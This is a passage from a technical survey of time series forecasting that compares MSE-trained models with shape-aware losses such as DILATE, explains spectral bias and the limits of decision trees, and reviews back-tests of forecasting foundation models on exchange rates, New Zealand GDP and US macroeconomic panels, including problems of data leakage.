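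## Controlled experiments: simulated series and altered training objectives

Real data contain only one outcome for each date, so researchers cannot directly check how uncertain that outcome was. In a simulation, they can run the same process from the same starting point a thousand times. They can also train the same network twice, changing only the loss function, and attribute any consistent difference in the forecasts to the loss.

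### A thousand futures from one starting point

Green and colleagues used the Mackey–Glass system, an equation from physiology in which the change in a quantity depends partly on its value 17 steps earlier. The delay produces many irregular peaks and troughs, with no fixed cycle. They added noise at every step, generated 6,000 values, and trained linear regressions, neural networks and decision trees on the first 80%. Each model received the last 20 values and forecast the next 200.

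For selected test windows, they also ran the true system forward 1,000 times. The spread of these futures gives the conditional uncertainty gap, the share of the variance that no forecaster could predict. More noise and a longer horizon each widened the gap. The last column follows from the gaps they measured in one setting.

| Steps ahead | Gap | Standard deviation of ideal forecasts, relative to outcomes |
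|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 0.87 | 0.36 |

At 20 steps, the models with the lowest MSE also matched the distribution of outcomes well. At 200 steps, the models with the lowest MSE were too flat, and those with realistic swings had a higher MSE. To rule out bad training as the cause, Green and colleagues forecast directly from the simulated futures, without the models. The average of the futures had a lower MSE than a single future drawn at random, but the single future matched the distribution of outcomes better. The conflict between low MSE and realism therefore remains even when the forecaster knows the process exactly, as the accuracy–realism theorem implies.

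The next experiments used nine real datasets covering electricity, traffic, weather, air quality and exchange rates, with seven series from each and 200 horizons, for 12,600 comparisons in all. Accepting up to 5% more MSE gave a median 17.3% gain in realism. On the median dataset, however, the gain exceeded the extra MSE in only about 31% of comparisons. These two figures are consistent only if the 17.3% median excludes comparisons with no near-tied alternative. For exchange rates, the only financial data in the set, the median gain was 23.3%, and the gain exceeded the extra MSE in 24.4% of comparisons.

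This measure of realism also ignores the order of events. When Green and colleagues instead used dynamic time warping, which accounts for order, the median gain fell to 7% and the success rate to 10%. Making a forecast move by realistic amounts is often easy, but getting those movements in a realistic order is much harder.

### Direct and recursive forecasts

A direct forecaster predicts all 200 values at once. A recursive forecaster predicts the next value, adds it to the window as if it were an observation, and repeats. Green and colleagues counted how often each method came first on MSE and on realism. When a model predicted a whole distribution, they took either its average or a single random draw. The first two columns of figures are averages over the nine real datasets and the simulated one.

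| Method | Lowest MSE, all data | Most realistic, all data | Lowest MSE, exchange rates | Most realistic, exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, single forecast | 60% | 6% | 28% | 20% |
| Recursive, single forecast | 19% | 39% | 38% | 57% |
| Direct, average of a distribution | 19% | 2% | 34% | 8% |
| Direct, one random draw | 0% | 49% | 0% | 16% |

A direct forecaster trained on squared error learns the average of all possible paths at each horizon, and that average flattens as the horizon grows. A recursive forecaster follows one path, so if it has learned a system that oscillates, its forecast can keep oscillating for as long as it runs. But recursion does not create oscillation by itself. For a correctly fitted AR(1), both methods give the same smooth return to the mean.

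On exchange rates, recursion ranked first more often than any other method on both criteria, so the usual division does not hold everywhere. Recursive paths that fluctuate also do not date the turns correctly. With a gap of 0.87, most of what happens 200 steps ahead depends on shocks that have not yet occurred, so a forecast turn at step 180 is very little evidence of when the real series will turn.

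### The same uncertainty under different losses

Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, gave three foundation models a series that only ever takes the values 0 and 1. When the series alternated regularly, all three continued the pattern. When each value was a coin toss, the forecasts differed:

- Google's TimesFM, trained on squared error, moved towards the mean of 0.5.
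- Amazon's Chronos-Bolt, trained on quantiles, moved towards the median, which in this case can be any number from 0 to 1.
- The original Chronos, which sorts values into bins and learns a probability for each bin, gave forecasts near 0 or 1.

The Chronos forecasts look like the series, but a forecast of 0 or 1 has twice the expected squared error of a constant 0.5. The same ratio holds for any random draw from the true distribution compared with that distribution's mean. The three models also encode their inputs differently, so this comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the loss.

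### DILATE: training on shape and timing

Le Guen and Thome (2019), in *Shape and Time Distortion Loss for Training Deep Time Series Forecasting Models*, changed only the loss. They wanted forecasts of sudden changes, such as a drop in solar power, to keep their sharp edges. Their loss, DILATE, has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{shape}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{time}}.$$

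The shape term builds on dynamic time warping. Ordinary warping is awkward for training because its slope jumps whenever a different pairing of forecast and outcome points becomes the best one, and training relies on slopes to adjust the parameters. Le Guen and Thome therefore used a smoothed version that combines every possible pairing $A$, with most of the weight on those with a small total error $C(A)$:

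$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{shape}}=-\gamma\log\sum_A e^{-C(A)/\gamma}.$$

As $\gamma$ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary warping. They set it to 0.01.

Warping forgives delays, so a second term has to penalise them. Let $p_{hj}$ be the weight with which the smoothed pairing links step $h$ of the forecast to step $j$ of the outcome, and let $k$ be the number of steps. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{time}}=\sum_{h,j}p_{hj}\,\frac{(h-j)^2}{k^2}.$$

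Linking points two steps apart incurs four times the penalty of linking neighbours. The late drops in the earlier eight-period example, which had no shape error, would now receive a penalty that grows with the delay. However, the timing term does not work alone. When Le Guen and Thome reduced $\alpha$ towards zero, both the MSE and the shape error rose sharply, because little then kept the forecast close to the actual values.

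One of the three datasets was built to test this and consists of artificial steps. Each series has 40 time steps. The first 20 contain two peaks of random height and position, and the last 20 contain a single step up or down. The difference between the peaks' heights sets the size of the step. The distance between the peaks sets when the step occurs, apart from a random shift of up to three time steps. There were 500 series for training, 500 for choosing the settings and 500 for testing. The other two datasets were heartbeats and hourly road traffic in California.

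Le Guen and Thome trained a simple network and a recurrent network on each dataset with three losses: MSE, smoothed warping alone, and DILATE. The table gives averages over ten runs. Lower values are better, and the scales differ between rows.

| Data and measure | Simple: MSE | Simple: warping | Simple: DILATE | Recurrent: MSE | Recurrent: warping | Recurrent: DILATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
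| Steps, MSE | 1.65 | 4.82 | 1.67 | 1.10 | 2.31 | 1.21 |
| Steps, shape error | 38.6 | 27.3 | 32.1 | 24.6 | 22.7 | 23.1 |
| Steps, timing error | 15.3 | 26.9 | 13.8 | 17.2 | 20.0 | 14.8 |
| Heartbeats, MSE | 31.5 | 70.9 | 37.2 | 21.2 | 75.1 | 30.3 |
| Heartbeats, shape error | 19.5 | 18.4 | 17.7 | 17.8 | 17.1 | 16.1 |
| Heartbeats, timing error | 7.58 | 38.9 | 7.21 | 8.27 | 27.2 | 6.59 |
| Traffic, MSE | 0.62 | 2.52 | 1.93 | 0.89 | 2.22 | 1.00 |
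| Traffic, shape error | 24.6 | 23.4 | 23.1 | 24.6 | 22.6 | 23.0 |
| Traffic, timing error | 16.8 | 27.4 | 16.7 | 15.4 | 22.3 | 14.4 |

Training with DILATE gave a lower shape error than training with MSE in all six comparisons, significantly so in five. Timing error was also lower in all six, but significantly in only three. The effect on MSE varied a lot. It was statistically no worse in three comparisons, but on the traffic data the simple network's MSE tripled, while its shape error improved by 6% and its timing error barely changed.

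The improvement in timing was also small in practical terms. Le Guen and Thome located the abrupt changes in each forecast and outcome and measured the largest distance between a change in one and the nearest change in the other. For the recurrent network on the artificial steps, DILATE reduced this distance from 2.87 time steps to 2.70. The random shift of up to three time steps limits how accurate the timing can be under any loss. A network trained with DILATE forecasts a sharp edge at a single date, whereas one trained with MSE spreads the edge over all the plausible dates.

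Some of the bluntness came from the model. Under MSE training, replacing the simple network with the recurrent one cut the shape error on the artificial steps from 38.6 to 24.6. Training the simple network with DILATE instead cut it only to 32.1. A better network trained with MSE may already produce a sharper forecast, which is worth checking before changing the loss.

### Later shape-aware losses

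*Deep Time Series Forecasting with Shape and Temporal Criteria* (Le Guen and Thome, 2021) repeated the test with two stronger networks, N-BEATS and Informer. The DILATE loss made little difference on electricity demand. On transformer temperatures 96 hours ahead, it cut N-BEATS's timing error from 21.6 to 11.4 and its MSE from 32.5 to 26.0, but raised Informer's MSE from 28.2 to 32.5.

They also trained a model, STRIPE++, to produce a set of sharp forecasts that differ in shape and timing. To test it, they gave each artificial series ten possible futures, with steps of different sizes and dates, and measured the distance from each future to the nearest forecast. A model that generates random forecasts, trained with DILATE alone, had a distance of 33.9 because its forecasts missed many of the possible dates. STRIPE++ reduced this to 17.9 with almost no loss of quality in the individual forecasts.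 Its continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better, was 48.6, compared with 62.2 for the DILATE model.

A set like this suits an uncertain turning point better than a single forecast does, since one forecast in the set can fall sharply in March and another in June. Scoring the set on real data is harder because only one future occurs. Researchers often report the error of the best forecast in the set, but nobody knows which forecast that is until the outcome arrives. On traffic data, the best STRIPE++ forecast had an error of 6.7, against 7.8 for a single N-BEATS forecast trained on MSE, but the average STRIPE++ forecast scored 10.0. *Dirichlet-Guided Group Forecasting for Alleviating Over-smoothing in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports improvements in both the best and the average forecast over the foundation model it builds on, which is stronger evidence than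 an improvement in the best forecast alone.

*Patch-wise Structural Loss for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) notes that warping is slow to compute on long series and compares the statistics of short segments instead. *Towards Measuring and Modeling Geometric Structures in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) adds the squared error of period-to-period changes and terms for frequencies and perceptual features. *CP Loss* (2026) trains a filter together with the forecaster and measures the error after filtering, so the comparison adapts to each variable.

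Adding the squared error of changes sounds like a way to get sharper turns, but it has the same ideal forecast as ordinary squared error. The mean of a change is the change in the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{t+1}-Y_t\mid X]=\mathbb{E}[Y_{t+1}\mid X]-\mathbb{E}[Y_t\mid X].$$

If a fall is certain but its date is not, the best forecast under this loss is still a gradual decline. The extra term can help only a network that has not yet reached the conditional mean. Under a warping loss, by contrast, the best forecast can include a sudden drop, because the way the loss pairs forecast points with observed points depends on the forecast.

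*CoRe* (2026) compared several losses on the same transformer. On weather data, the test MSE was 0.269 after training on MSE, 0.286 with DILATE and 0.292 with smoothed warping. CoRe's own loss, which also penalises errors in the relationships between variables, reached 0.251. With unlimited data and perfect training, no other loss could produce a lower test MSE than training on MSE, so the MSE-trained network's forecasts must have been some way from the conditional mean. A better loss can therefore correct a model's shortcomings as well as change its target, and separating the two effects requires a comparison like this one.

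### Giving rare events more weight

Another approach multiplies the squared error by a weight $w$ that is larger for rare outcomes. The ideal forecast then becomes

$$f(X)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[wY\mid X]}{\mathbb{E}[w\mid X]}.$$

In the economy that grows by 2.5% or −2%, giving recessions a weight of $w$ has the same effect as replacing their probability $p$ with $wp/(1-p+wp)$. The forecaster exaggerates the risk by a known amount:

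| Weight on recessions | Growth forecast when the true risk is 10% | Increase in MSE at that risk | True risk at which the forecast turns negative | False warnings at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.05% | – | 56% | 44% |
| 3 | 1.38% | 25% | 29% | 71% |
| 10 | 0.13% | 202% | 11% | 89% |

The heavier weights give earlier warnings only by lowering the threshold for a warning, not by adding information about when a recession will start.

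Giving extreme values modestly more weight in training can improve weather forecasts. Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting*, trained a network on storms and rainfall, where more than 90% of the training samples were low-intensity events. Their weight rises smoothly from 1 for common values to 3 for the most extreme. They report better forecasts of intense events and no worse forecasts of ordinary ones, but warn that weights with no upper limit can destabilise training or produce unrealistically strong storms. *A Study on Monthly Marine Heatwave Forecasts in New Zealand* (2025) found a clearer trade-off between accuracy on normal and on extreme sea temperatures. Of the losses tested, only the study's own produced models that could forecast heatwaves at longer horizons, but these models did not generally beat simple fixed-lag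 models.

A forecaster who already has a probability can change the alarm threshold without retraining the model. *EVEREST* (2026), which predicts solar flares, found that the best threshold fell from 0.460 to 0.240 when a missed flare was counted as 20 times as bad as a false alarm. With perfectly calibrated probabilities and plenty of data, the best threshold would be 1/21, or about 0.05. Changing the threshold doesn't change the probabilities, so cautious and relaxed users can share the same forecast.

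*Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series* (Dumitrescu, Peignon and Thomas, 2026) studies weighting on simulated bubbles, which grow and then collapse. In one setting, the chance that a very large bubble survives for $h$ more periods is $0.9^{1.4h}$, or 86% for one period, 74% for two and 48% for five. The risk of collapse is 14% each period however long the bubble has lasted, so even someone who knows the process exactly cannot predict when it will collapse. As in the recession example, a single forecast falls between continued growth and collapse.

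Their network predicts the whole distribution and gives extra weight to forecasts that start from an extreme value. If 5% of the training observations are extreme, each counts 20 times as much as an ordinary one. These weights depend on the current value rather than the outcome, so they would cancel out of the formula above if the network were perfectly flexible. Dumitrescu and colleagues nevertheless say that weighting makes the model overestimate the probability of extreme events, and they correct this with a separate sample of 1,000 observations. After the correction, the network's forecasts two periods ahead showed growth and collapse as two distinct peaks, more clearly than those of four rival methods given the same correction.

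### Do networks learn slow movements first?

A sharp peak contains fast components as well as slow ones. If a network learns only the slow components, it draws a rounded hill. *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes spectral bias as the tendency of networks to learn slow components earlier in training than fast ones. In a simplified account, the error in a component of frequency $\omega$ shrinks during training as

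$$e_\omega(t)=e_\omega(0)\,e^{-\lambda_\omega t},$$

where $t$ is training time and $\lambda_\omega$ is usually larger for slow components. If it is ten times larger, the fast error has fallen by only 37% when the slow error has fallen by 99%. A researcher who stops training at that point gets a good trend and poor corners.

Sun, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *FreIE*, demonstrated this by training a small network on

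$$y=\sin x+2\sin 2x+3\sin 3x.$$

The slowest wave converged first, even though the fastest was three times as large. A recurrent network also learned slow waves more quickly. These curves contain no noise, so every component is predictable and the delay comes from the training.

Yu and colleagues found a related fault in Chronos-Bolt, which groups consecutive values into patches before processing them. They trained one version with patches of 16 values and another with single values, then tested both on a signal made of a slow and a fast wave. The version with 16-value patches largely missed the fast wave. In monthly data, a patch of that size spans 16 months, which is longer than the average post-war US recession.

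But smoothing can also help, because a forecaster that follows every fast movement will also follow the noise. When Yu and colleagues added a growing number of random outliers to a sine wave, the version with large patches became the more accurate one.

On real data, Sun and colleagues measured the errors of ten models by frequency, using readings from an electricity transformer. Five of the ten are shown here:

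| Model | Error, slowest 10% of frequencies | Error, next 40% | Error, fastest 50% | Overall MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FITS | 0.15 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 0.272 |
| TiDE | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.289 |
| TimesNet | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.320 |
| DLinear | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1.77 | 0.343 |
| Crossformer | 0.55 | 0.94 | 2.13 | 0.699 |

Nine of the ten models had larger errors on the fastest half of the components than on the slowest tenth. TimesNet was the exception, and its overall MSE was 18% higher than that of FITS. Sun and colleagues attribute this to overfitting of the fast components.

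They treat the general pattern as evidence of spectral bias, but an ideal forecaster could produce it too, because fast movements in real data are often unpredictable and the conditional mean leaves out what can't be predicted. The experiments with noise-free waves show that networks can also miss fast movements they could have learned. The transformer readings cannot show how often this happens. To find out for an economic series, a researcher would need to train the network for longer, or with smaller patches, and check whether its forecasts of new turning points improve.

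### Why tree ensembles stop at the edge of their data

Decision trees have a limit of a different kind. Suppose an index has risen steadily from 100 to 112 in steps of 2, and a tree with three leaves learns to forecast the next value from the latest one. Each leaf returns the average of its training outcomes:

| Latest value | Training outcomes | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Below 103 | 102, 104 | 103 |
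| 103 to 107 | 106, 108 | 107 |
| Above 107 | 110, 112 | 111 |

The forecast is 111 whether the index reaches 120 or 200. A random forest of such trees could not forecast above 112. Gradient boosting sums trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it, and the sum can go slightly outside the training range. Its forecasts still stop changing once the inputs pass the last split.

The usual remedy is to forecast the change and add it to the latest value. Every change in this training data is +2, so a tree trained on changes always forecasts a rise of 2. Here are both trees as the index climbs to 120 and then falls by 3 a month:

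| Outcome | Tree trained on levels | Error | Tree trained on changes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 114 | 111 | +3 | 114 | 0 |
| 116 | 111 | +5 | 116 | 0 |
| 118 | 111 | +7 | 118 | 0 |
| 120 (peak) | 111 | +9 | 120 | 0 |
| 117 | 111 | +6 | 122 | −5 |
| 114 | 111 | +3 | 119 | −5 |
| 111 | 111 | 0 | 116 | −5 |
| 108 | 111 | −3 | 113 | −5 |

Training on changes cuts the MSE from 27.3 to 12.5, but the tree cannot forecast a fall because its training data contain none. The tree trained on levels does not predict the peak either. Its average error during the decline is smaller (3 versus 5) because the index happens to fall back towards the tree's constant forecast.

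A tree trained on changes could forecast a decline if its training data included falls, but the decline could be no steeper than the worst one in that data. A model trained only on mild recessions would therefore understate a severe one even if it got the date right. The decision-tree experiments by Green and colleagues do not test this limit, because the Mackey–Glass system stays within much the same range throughout. A test would have to withhold the largest movements from training and then compare how well trees fitted to levels, trees fitted to changes and a linear model forecast them.

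### What a simulation leaves out

Green and colleagues trained their models on 4,800 values from a system whose rules never changed, equivalent to 400 years of monthly data without a structural break. Le Guen and Thome trained theirs on 500 examples of sudden steps, each with a size and approximate date that could be predicted from the two earlier peaks. The United States has had only about a dozen recessions since 1945. A network that learns to use a warning signal from 500 examples might not learn it from twelve, and economic data may not contain a signal that reliable.

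Simulations also tend to give the forecaster a model of the correct form. Dumitrescu and colleagues estimated the parameters in their simulations from only 300 observations, which is realistic, but assumed that the form of the process was known. An economist has to choose the form as well, and a wrong choice can make a well-calibrated distribution misleading.

Unlike the Mackey–Glass system, an economy also changes when people react to forecasts. If a central bank cuts interest rates because a model predicts a recession, and the cut prevents the recession, the warning will count as a false alarm even though it was useful.

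## Back-tests on exchange rates, output and employment

Back-tests on real data are affected by data revisions, structural breaks and a shortage of recessions, which simulations leave out. How much a forecaster can improve on a simple benchmark depends on the series. Exchange rates are nearly unpredictable, output growth is a little easier to predict, and employment, which changes slowly, is easier still.

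### Fifteen minutes of the euro–dollar rate

If the best forecast of a price is a flat line, a flexible network that predicts movements can only add error. Andreoletti checked this on the euro–dollar exchange rate, recorded every 30 seconds between December 2020 and July 2025. Each of 1,159 trading days supplied one forecasting problem, which was to predict the next 30 prices (15 minutes) from the 451 prices between 13:00 and 16:45 UTC. The models were trained on the earliest 811 days and tested on the last 20%, about 233 days.

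The simple forecaster was the one-parameter, almost persistence-like rule from his theoretical comparison. The other model was PatchTST, a transformer that processes the prices in patches.

PatchTST's average squared error was 1.71 times that of the simple flat-line forecaster, and its error was larger on 92% of the test days. PatchTST did worse at almost every point of the error distribution, so a few extreme days cannot explain the gap. If the flat line is the conditional mean, the average squared distance between the two forecasts was 71% of the unavoidable error. For the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies old noise in full, the figure would be at least 100%.

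However, 811 examples are very few for a transformer, and Andreoletti took only one from each day. The result may therefore show only that a flexible model does badly with too little data, not that flexibility does harm at any sample size. Larger versions of the network fell further behind in preliminary runs, but that is consistent with both explanations. The test also scored whole paths and did not count turning points. Unlike the flat line, PatchTST's forecasts could rise and fall, but any turns it got right did not make up for its other errors.

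Results on monthly data are similar. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models*, compared six forecasters, two of them foundation models, on the dollar–pound rate over 1985–2019 at horizons of one, three, six and twelve months. They divided each RMSE by that of an AR(1) fitted to monthly changes. All 24 ratios lay between 1.00 and 1.09, so none of the six beat the AR(1). For the S&P 500 index, the ratios ranged from 1.00 to 1.05.

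### New Zealand before, during and after Covid-19

Jetwiriyanon and colleagues back-tested three families of foundation models on New Zealand's economy: Nixtla's TimeGPT, and Chronos and Moirai in three sizes each. The target was year-on-year growth in GDP and three broad sectors, from the third quarter of 1999 to the third quarter of 2024. Each model forecast one quarter ahead using only the series' past values, with no further training. The benchmarks were persistence, which here repeats the last growth rate, and ARIMA, a family of linear models that forecast from past values and past errors.

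The table gives the RMSE for GDP growth in percentage points. The last column is the p-value of a test against persistence in the Covid window. It is the probability of a difference in accuracy at least this large if the two forecasters were equally good.

| | 2017–19 | 2020–22 | 2023 to Q3 2024 | p-value, 2020–22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.50 | 8.54 | 1.12 | – |
| ARIMA | 0.45 | 8.35 | 1.96 | – |
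| TimeGPT | 0.51 | 7.30 | 3.03 | 0.27 |
| Chronos, small | 0.47 | 6.21 | 1.21 | 0.25 |
| Chronos, base | 0.55 | 5.98 | 1.27 | 0.20 |
| Chronos, large | 0.40 | 8.26 | 1.20 | 0.25 |
| Moirai, small | 0.31 | 4.17 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Moirai, base | 0.29 | 2.83 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| Moirai, large | 0.20 | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Covid-19 multiplied every model's error by roughly ten to twenty. All seven foundation models still had smaller errors than persistence in those years, and the middle-sized Moirai's error was a third of persistence's. The largest versions of Chronos and Moirai both did worse in the crisis than the middle-sized ones.

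The largest differences in the table are the least certain, because the crisis window has only twelve quarters and a few enormous swings dominate it. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues used the Diebold–Mariano test, which compares the average difference in loss between two forecasters with how much that difference varies from date to date. No foundation model beat persistence at the 5% level during Covid-19 on any of the four series. Against ARIMA, 8 of the 28 comparisons were significant, all for Moirai. In the calm years of 2017–19, Moirai beat persistence significantly in 11 of 12 comparisons, although the gains for GDP were a fraction of a percentage point.

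Persistence is also an easy benchmark to beat after a sudden collapse in a series of annual growth rates. Suppose output is 100 in every quarter except one, when it drops to 90. Annual growth falls to −10% in that quarter, then jumps to +11.1% a year later, when the bad quarter becomes the base. One forecaster repeats the last growth rate, while another assumes output will stay at its last level and calculates growth from that level.

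| Quarter | Output | Annual growth (%) | Forecast from last growth rate | Forecast from last level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 100 | +11.1 | 0 | +11.1 |
| 7 | 100 | 0 | +11.1 | 0 |
| 8 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over the eight quarters, the RMSE is 7.5 for the first forecaster and 5.0 for the second. The second forecaster's error is a third lower even though it missed both the collapse and the recovery of output by a full quarter. Its advantage came only from the rebound in quarter 6, which anyone could calculate from data already published. A foundation model that has learned how annual growth rates behave could lower its error in the same way without predicting a crisis.

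This effect is unlikely to explain all of Moirai's lead. Using only past growth, the middle-sized version had 89% less squared error than persistence during Covid-19, compared with 55% less in the example. Its squared errors over the twelve quarters totalled about 96, so no forecast could have missed by more than about 9.8 points, and a miss that large would require the other eleven forecasts to be perfect. In the US data that Carriero and colleagues used, the largest Moirai reduced the error in one-month-ahead forecasts of industrial production by only 5% relative to an AR(1).

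One possible explanation is leakage, since Jetwiriyanon and colleagues acknowledge that the models' training data may have included the New Zealand series. The series also came from Statistics New Zealand's release for the end of 2024, so the models received revised figures rather than those available each quarter. The same reservations apply to a comparison with the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's forecasts for 2009 to early 2019. Moirai's RMSE for quarterly GDP growth was 0.27, against 0.49 for the bank's boosted-tree model and 0.63 for its factor model. The bank's models used a broad set of indicators but made their forecasts in real time.

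Chronos beat persistence while growth was swinging violently during the crisis, but from 2023 persistence had a lower error than ARIMA, TimeGPT and all three versions of Chronos. TimeGPT's error was 2.7 times that of persistence. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues found that the foundation models tended to overshoot just after a shock had faded and then drift back. They recommend correcting forecasts for recent errors in the first quarters after a shock fades.

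The study also reports continuous ranked probability scores. For all nine models, the average score for GDP is within 0.01 of the mean absolute error. The two measures are equal when the forecast is a single number, so these scores are probably little help in judging whether any model gave a realistic probability of a slump.

### A large panel of US series

With dozens of series instead of four, it is easier to tell a general advantage from a lucky one. FRED-MD is a database of more than 100 monthly US indicators, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis maintains. In their 2025 study, Carriero and colleagues used 120 of its series to compare five families of foundation models with three kinds of statistical model:

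- a Bayesian VAR, which pulls its coefficients towards simple values to limit overfitting;
- a factor model, which condenses the panel into a common movement and adds it to an autoregression;
- BART, an ensemble of small regression trees.

The back-tests start with statistical models fitted to data for 1960–84 and then move forward month by month. The next table shows the RMSE of forecasts for 1985–2019 as a ratio to that of an AR(1). A higher ratio means the model did worse relative to the AR(1).

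| | Median, 1 month | Highest, 1 month | Median, 12 months | Highest, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian VAR | 0.98 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| Factor model | 0.97 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| BART | 1.02 | 1.42 | 1.02 | 1.91 |
| Moirai, large | 1.00 | 1.44 | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| TimesFM | 1.01 | 1.48 | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| TimeGPT | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.06 | 1.52 |
| Tiny Time Mixers | 1.04 | 2.96 | 1.00 | 2.26 |
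| Lag-Llama | 1.02 | 7.27 | 1.01 | 2.43 |

On a typical series, no model improved much on the AR(1), and most were almost equally accurate a year ahead. The foundation models were less reliable and occasionally produced forecasts that Carriero and colleagues call patently unreasonable. Training Moirai and TimesFM further on the US data took about ten hours per model and made little difference.

Employment was the main exception. At a three-month horizon, the Bayesian VAR, the factor model, Moirai and TimesFM all cut the error by 21–25% for payroll employment, compared with 1–6% for industrial production. Once employment starts to fall, it tends to keep falling, so a model can forecast much of a downturn correctly after seeing its first few months.

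Carriero and colleagues left out forecasts made between March and June 2020 from their 2020–22 results. Even so, every model did worse relative to the AR(1) than before the pandemic. The large Moirai stood out among the foundation models but only matched the factor model and the Bayesian VAR. The statistical models made some very large errors in the second half of 2020, perhaps because their inputs now included the extreme figures from the spring.

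### The housing slump that TimesFM seemed to foresee

TimesFM appears to have forecast one turning point, the collapse in US housing starts (the number of new homes on which builders begin work) around the 2007–09 financial crisis. It predicted the slump almost perfectly twelve months ahead. The Bayesian VAR and the factor model registered it only after a delay, and the factor model never predicted how deep it would go. Over the whole test, TimesFM's error was 0.48 times that of the AR(1).

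But TimesFM's developers trained it on data that include those years. The model received only past values of the series as input, but its parameters reflected what had happened next in many other series. Carriero and colleagues suggest that it had in some sense learned to predict a change of behaviour around those dates. The exact series need not have been in the training set. A network trained on other series that collapsed in 2008 could learn that a certain pattern of boom in the mid-2000s precedes a slump.

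The same model did badly on two interest-rate spreads, the gaps between the federal funds rate and the yields on ten-year Treasuries and corporate bonds. It produced long stretches of baseless forecasts in the late 1980s and in 2017–19, and its year-ahead error was 15–22% higher than the AR(1)'s. Information about the future had helped the model on another series but did not prevent these failures.

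### Two forms of leakage

The housing forecast illustrates leakage of future values. Later data still influence a model's parameters if it was trained on them, even when they are withheld from its input. The training sets of Lag-Llama, Moirai and Tiny Time Mixers even included a large part of FRED-MD itself.

Leakage from later revisions is harder to notice, because revised figures can help even a model that uses no data from after the forecast date. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, cite evidence that revisions to US GDP growth average more than one percentage point at an annual rate. They also cite a study in which economic data lost much of their apparent power to predict bond returns once the researchers used the figures available at the time.

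Future values help only the models that trained on them, so they can reverse a ranking. Every model in a test receives the revised inputs, so these exaggerate overall accuracy more than they affect rankings, although a flexible model may benefit more from the cleaner data. In the table below, "onset" means the first months of the Covid-19 collapse.

| Back-test | Future values in training | Revised data | Covid-19 onset |
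|---|---|---|---|
| Euro–dollar rate | No, the test days came last | Market prices, with no such revisions | Before the sample begins |
| New Zealand | Possible for all foundation models | Yes | Included |
| US panel, 2025 study | Yes for foundation models, no for statistical models | Yes | Forecasts made in March–June 2020 left out |
| US panel, MACROCAST study | No for MACROCAST, possible for its foundation-model rivals | No, monthly vintages | Forecasts for January–June 2020 left out |

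Leakage of future values makes foundation models look better than they are, so it casts doubt only on the results where they win. The weak overall result in the 2025 US study is therefore fairly reliable, since models that had trained on much of the test data still failed to beat a Bayesian VAR. Moirai's large lead in New Zealand and TimesFM's success on housing are much less reliable. The euro–dollar test is free of leakage.

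### MACROCAST: training without hindsight

Retraining a large foundation model for every month of a back-test would take too much computation, so Carriero and colleagues built a small one, MACROCAST. It has about a million parameters, compared with 120 million for Chronos-2, and is trained in two stages.

The network first learns from about ten million artificial series. Some have trends or cycles, and others have steps, spikes or an average that switches between two levels. The series contain no real data, so the network cannot memorise the history it will later forecast. This training runs only once and takes a little over a day on one graphics processor.

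The second stage is repeated for each month of the test. The researchers take the vintage of FRED-MD published that month, fit Bayesian VARs, factor models and simple autoregressions to it, and use them to simulate artificial economies. They also cut the real data in that vintage into blocks of two to eight years and join the blocks in random order. This produces 2,100 artificial panels, 900 of them from the reshuffled blocks. The network then trains on these panels for nine minutes and forecasts the coming year. Because the simulated economies come from linear models, only the reshuffled blocks expose the network to the course of actual recessions in this stage.

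The design still involves some hindsight. Researchers who knew about 2008 and 2020 chose the artificial series, including some with abrupt steps and switching regimes. The standard transformations for each series also come from a study that used revised data. But neither gives the network any specific future value.

The test covered 123 series from August 1999 to December 2024. Carriero and colleagues compared each forecast with the figure available about six months after the month being forecast, to avoid both the rough first estimates and revisions made years later. MACROCAST beat the AR(1) in roughly 80% of combinations of series and horizon, and for 86% of series one month ahead.

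Most of these gains were small. The median ratio of MACROCAST's error to the AR(1)'s was 0.971 one month ahead, 0.987 at three months and 0.995 at twelve, so a typical error a year ahead fell by half a per cent. At the same horizons, the median ratios were 0.977, 0.993 and 0.996 for Chronos-2, and 0.991, 1.017 and 1.029 for the Bayesian VAR. MACROCAST's clearest strength was that it rarely did much worse than the AR(1). One month ahead, its error was more than 10% above the AR(1)'s for only about 1% of series.

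Three central indicators of the business cycle gave quite different results:

| | Months ahead | Bayesian VAR | Chronos-2 | MACROCAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll employment | 1 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| | 3 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| | 12 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Unemployment rate | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| | 3 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| | 12 | 1.05 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Industrial production | 1 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
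| | 3 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| | 12 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.00 |

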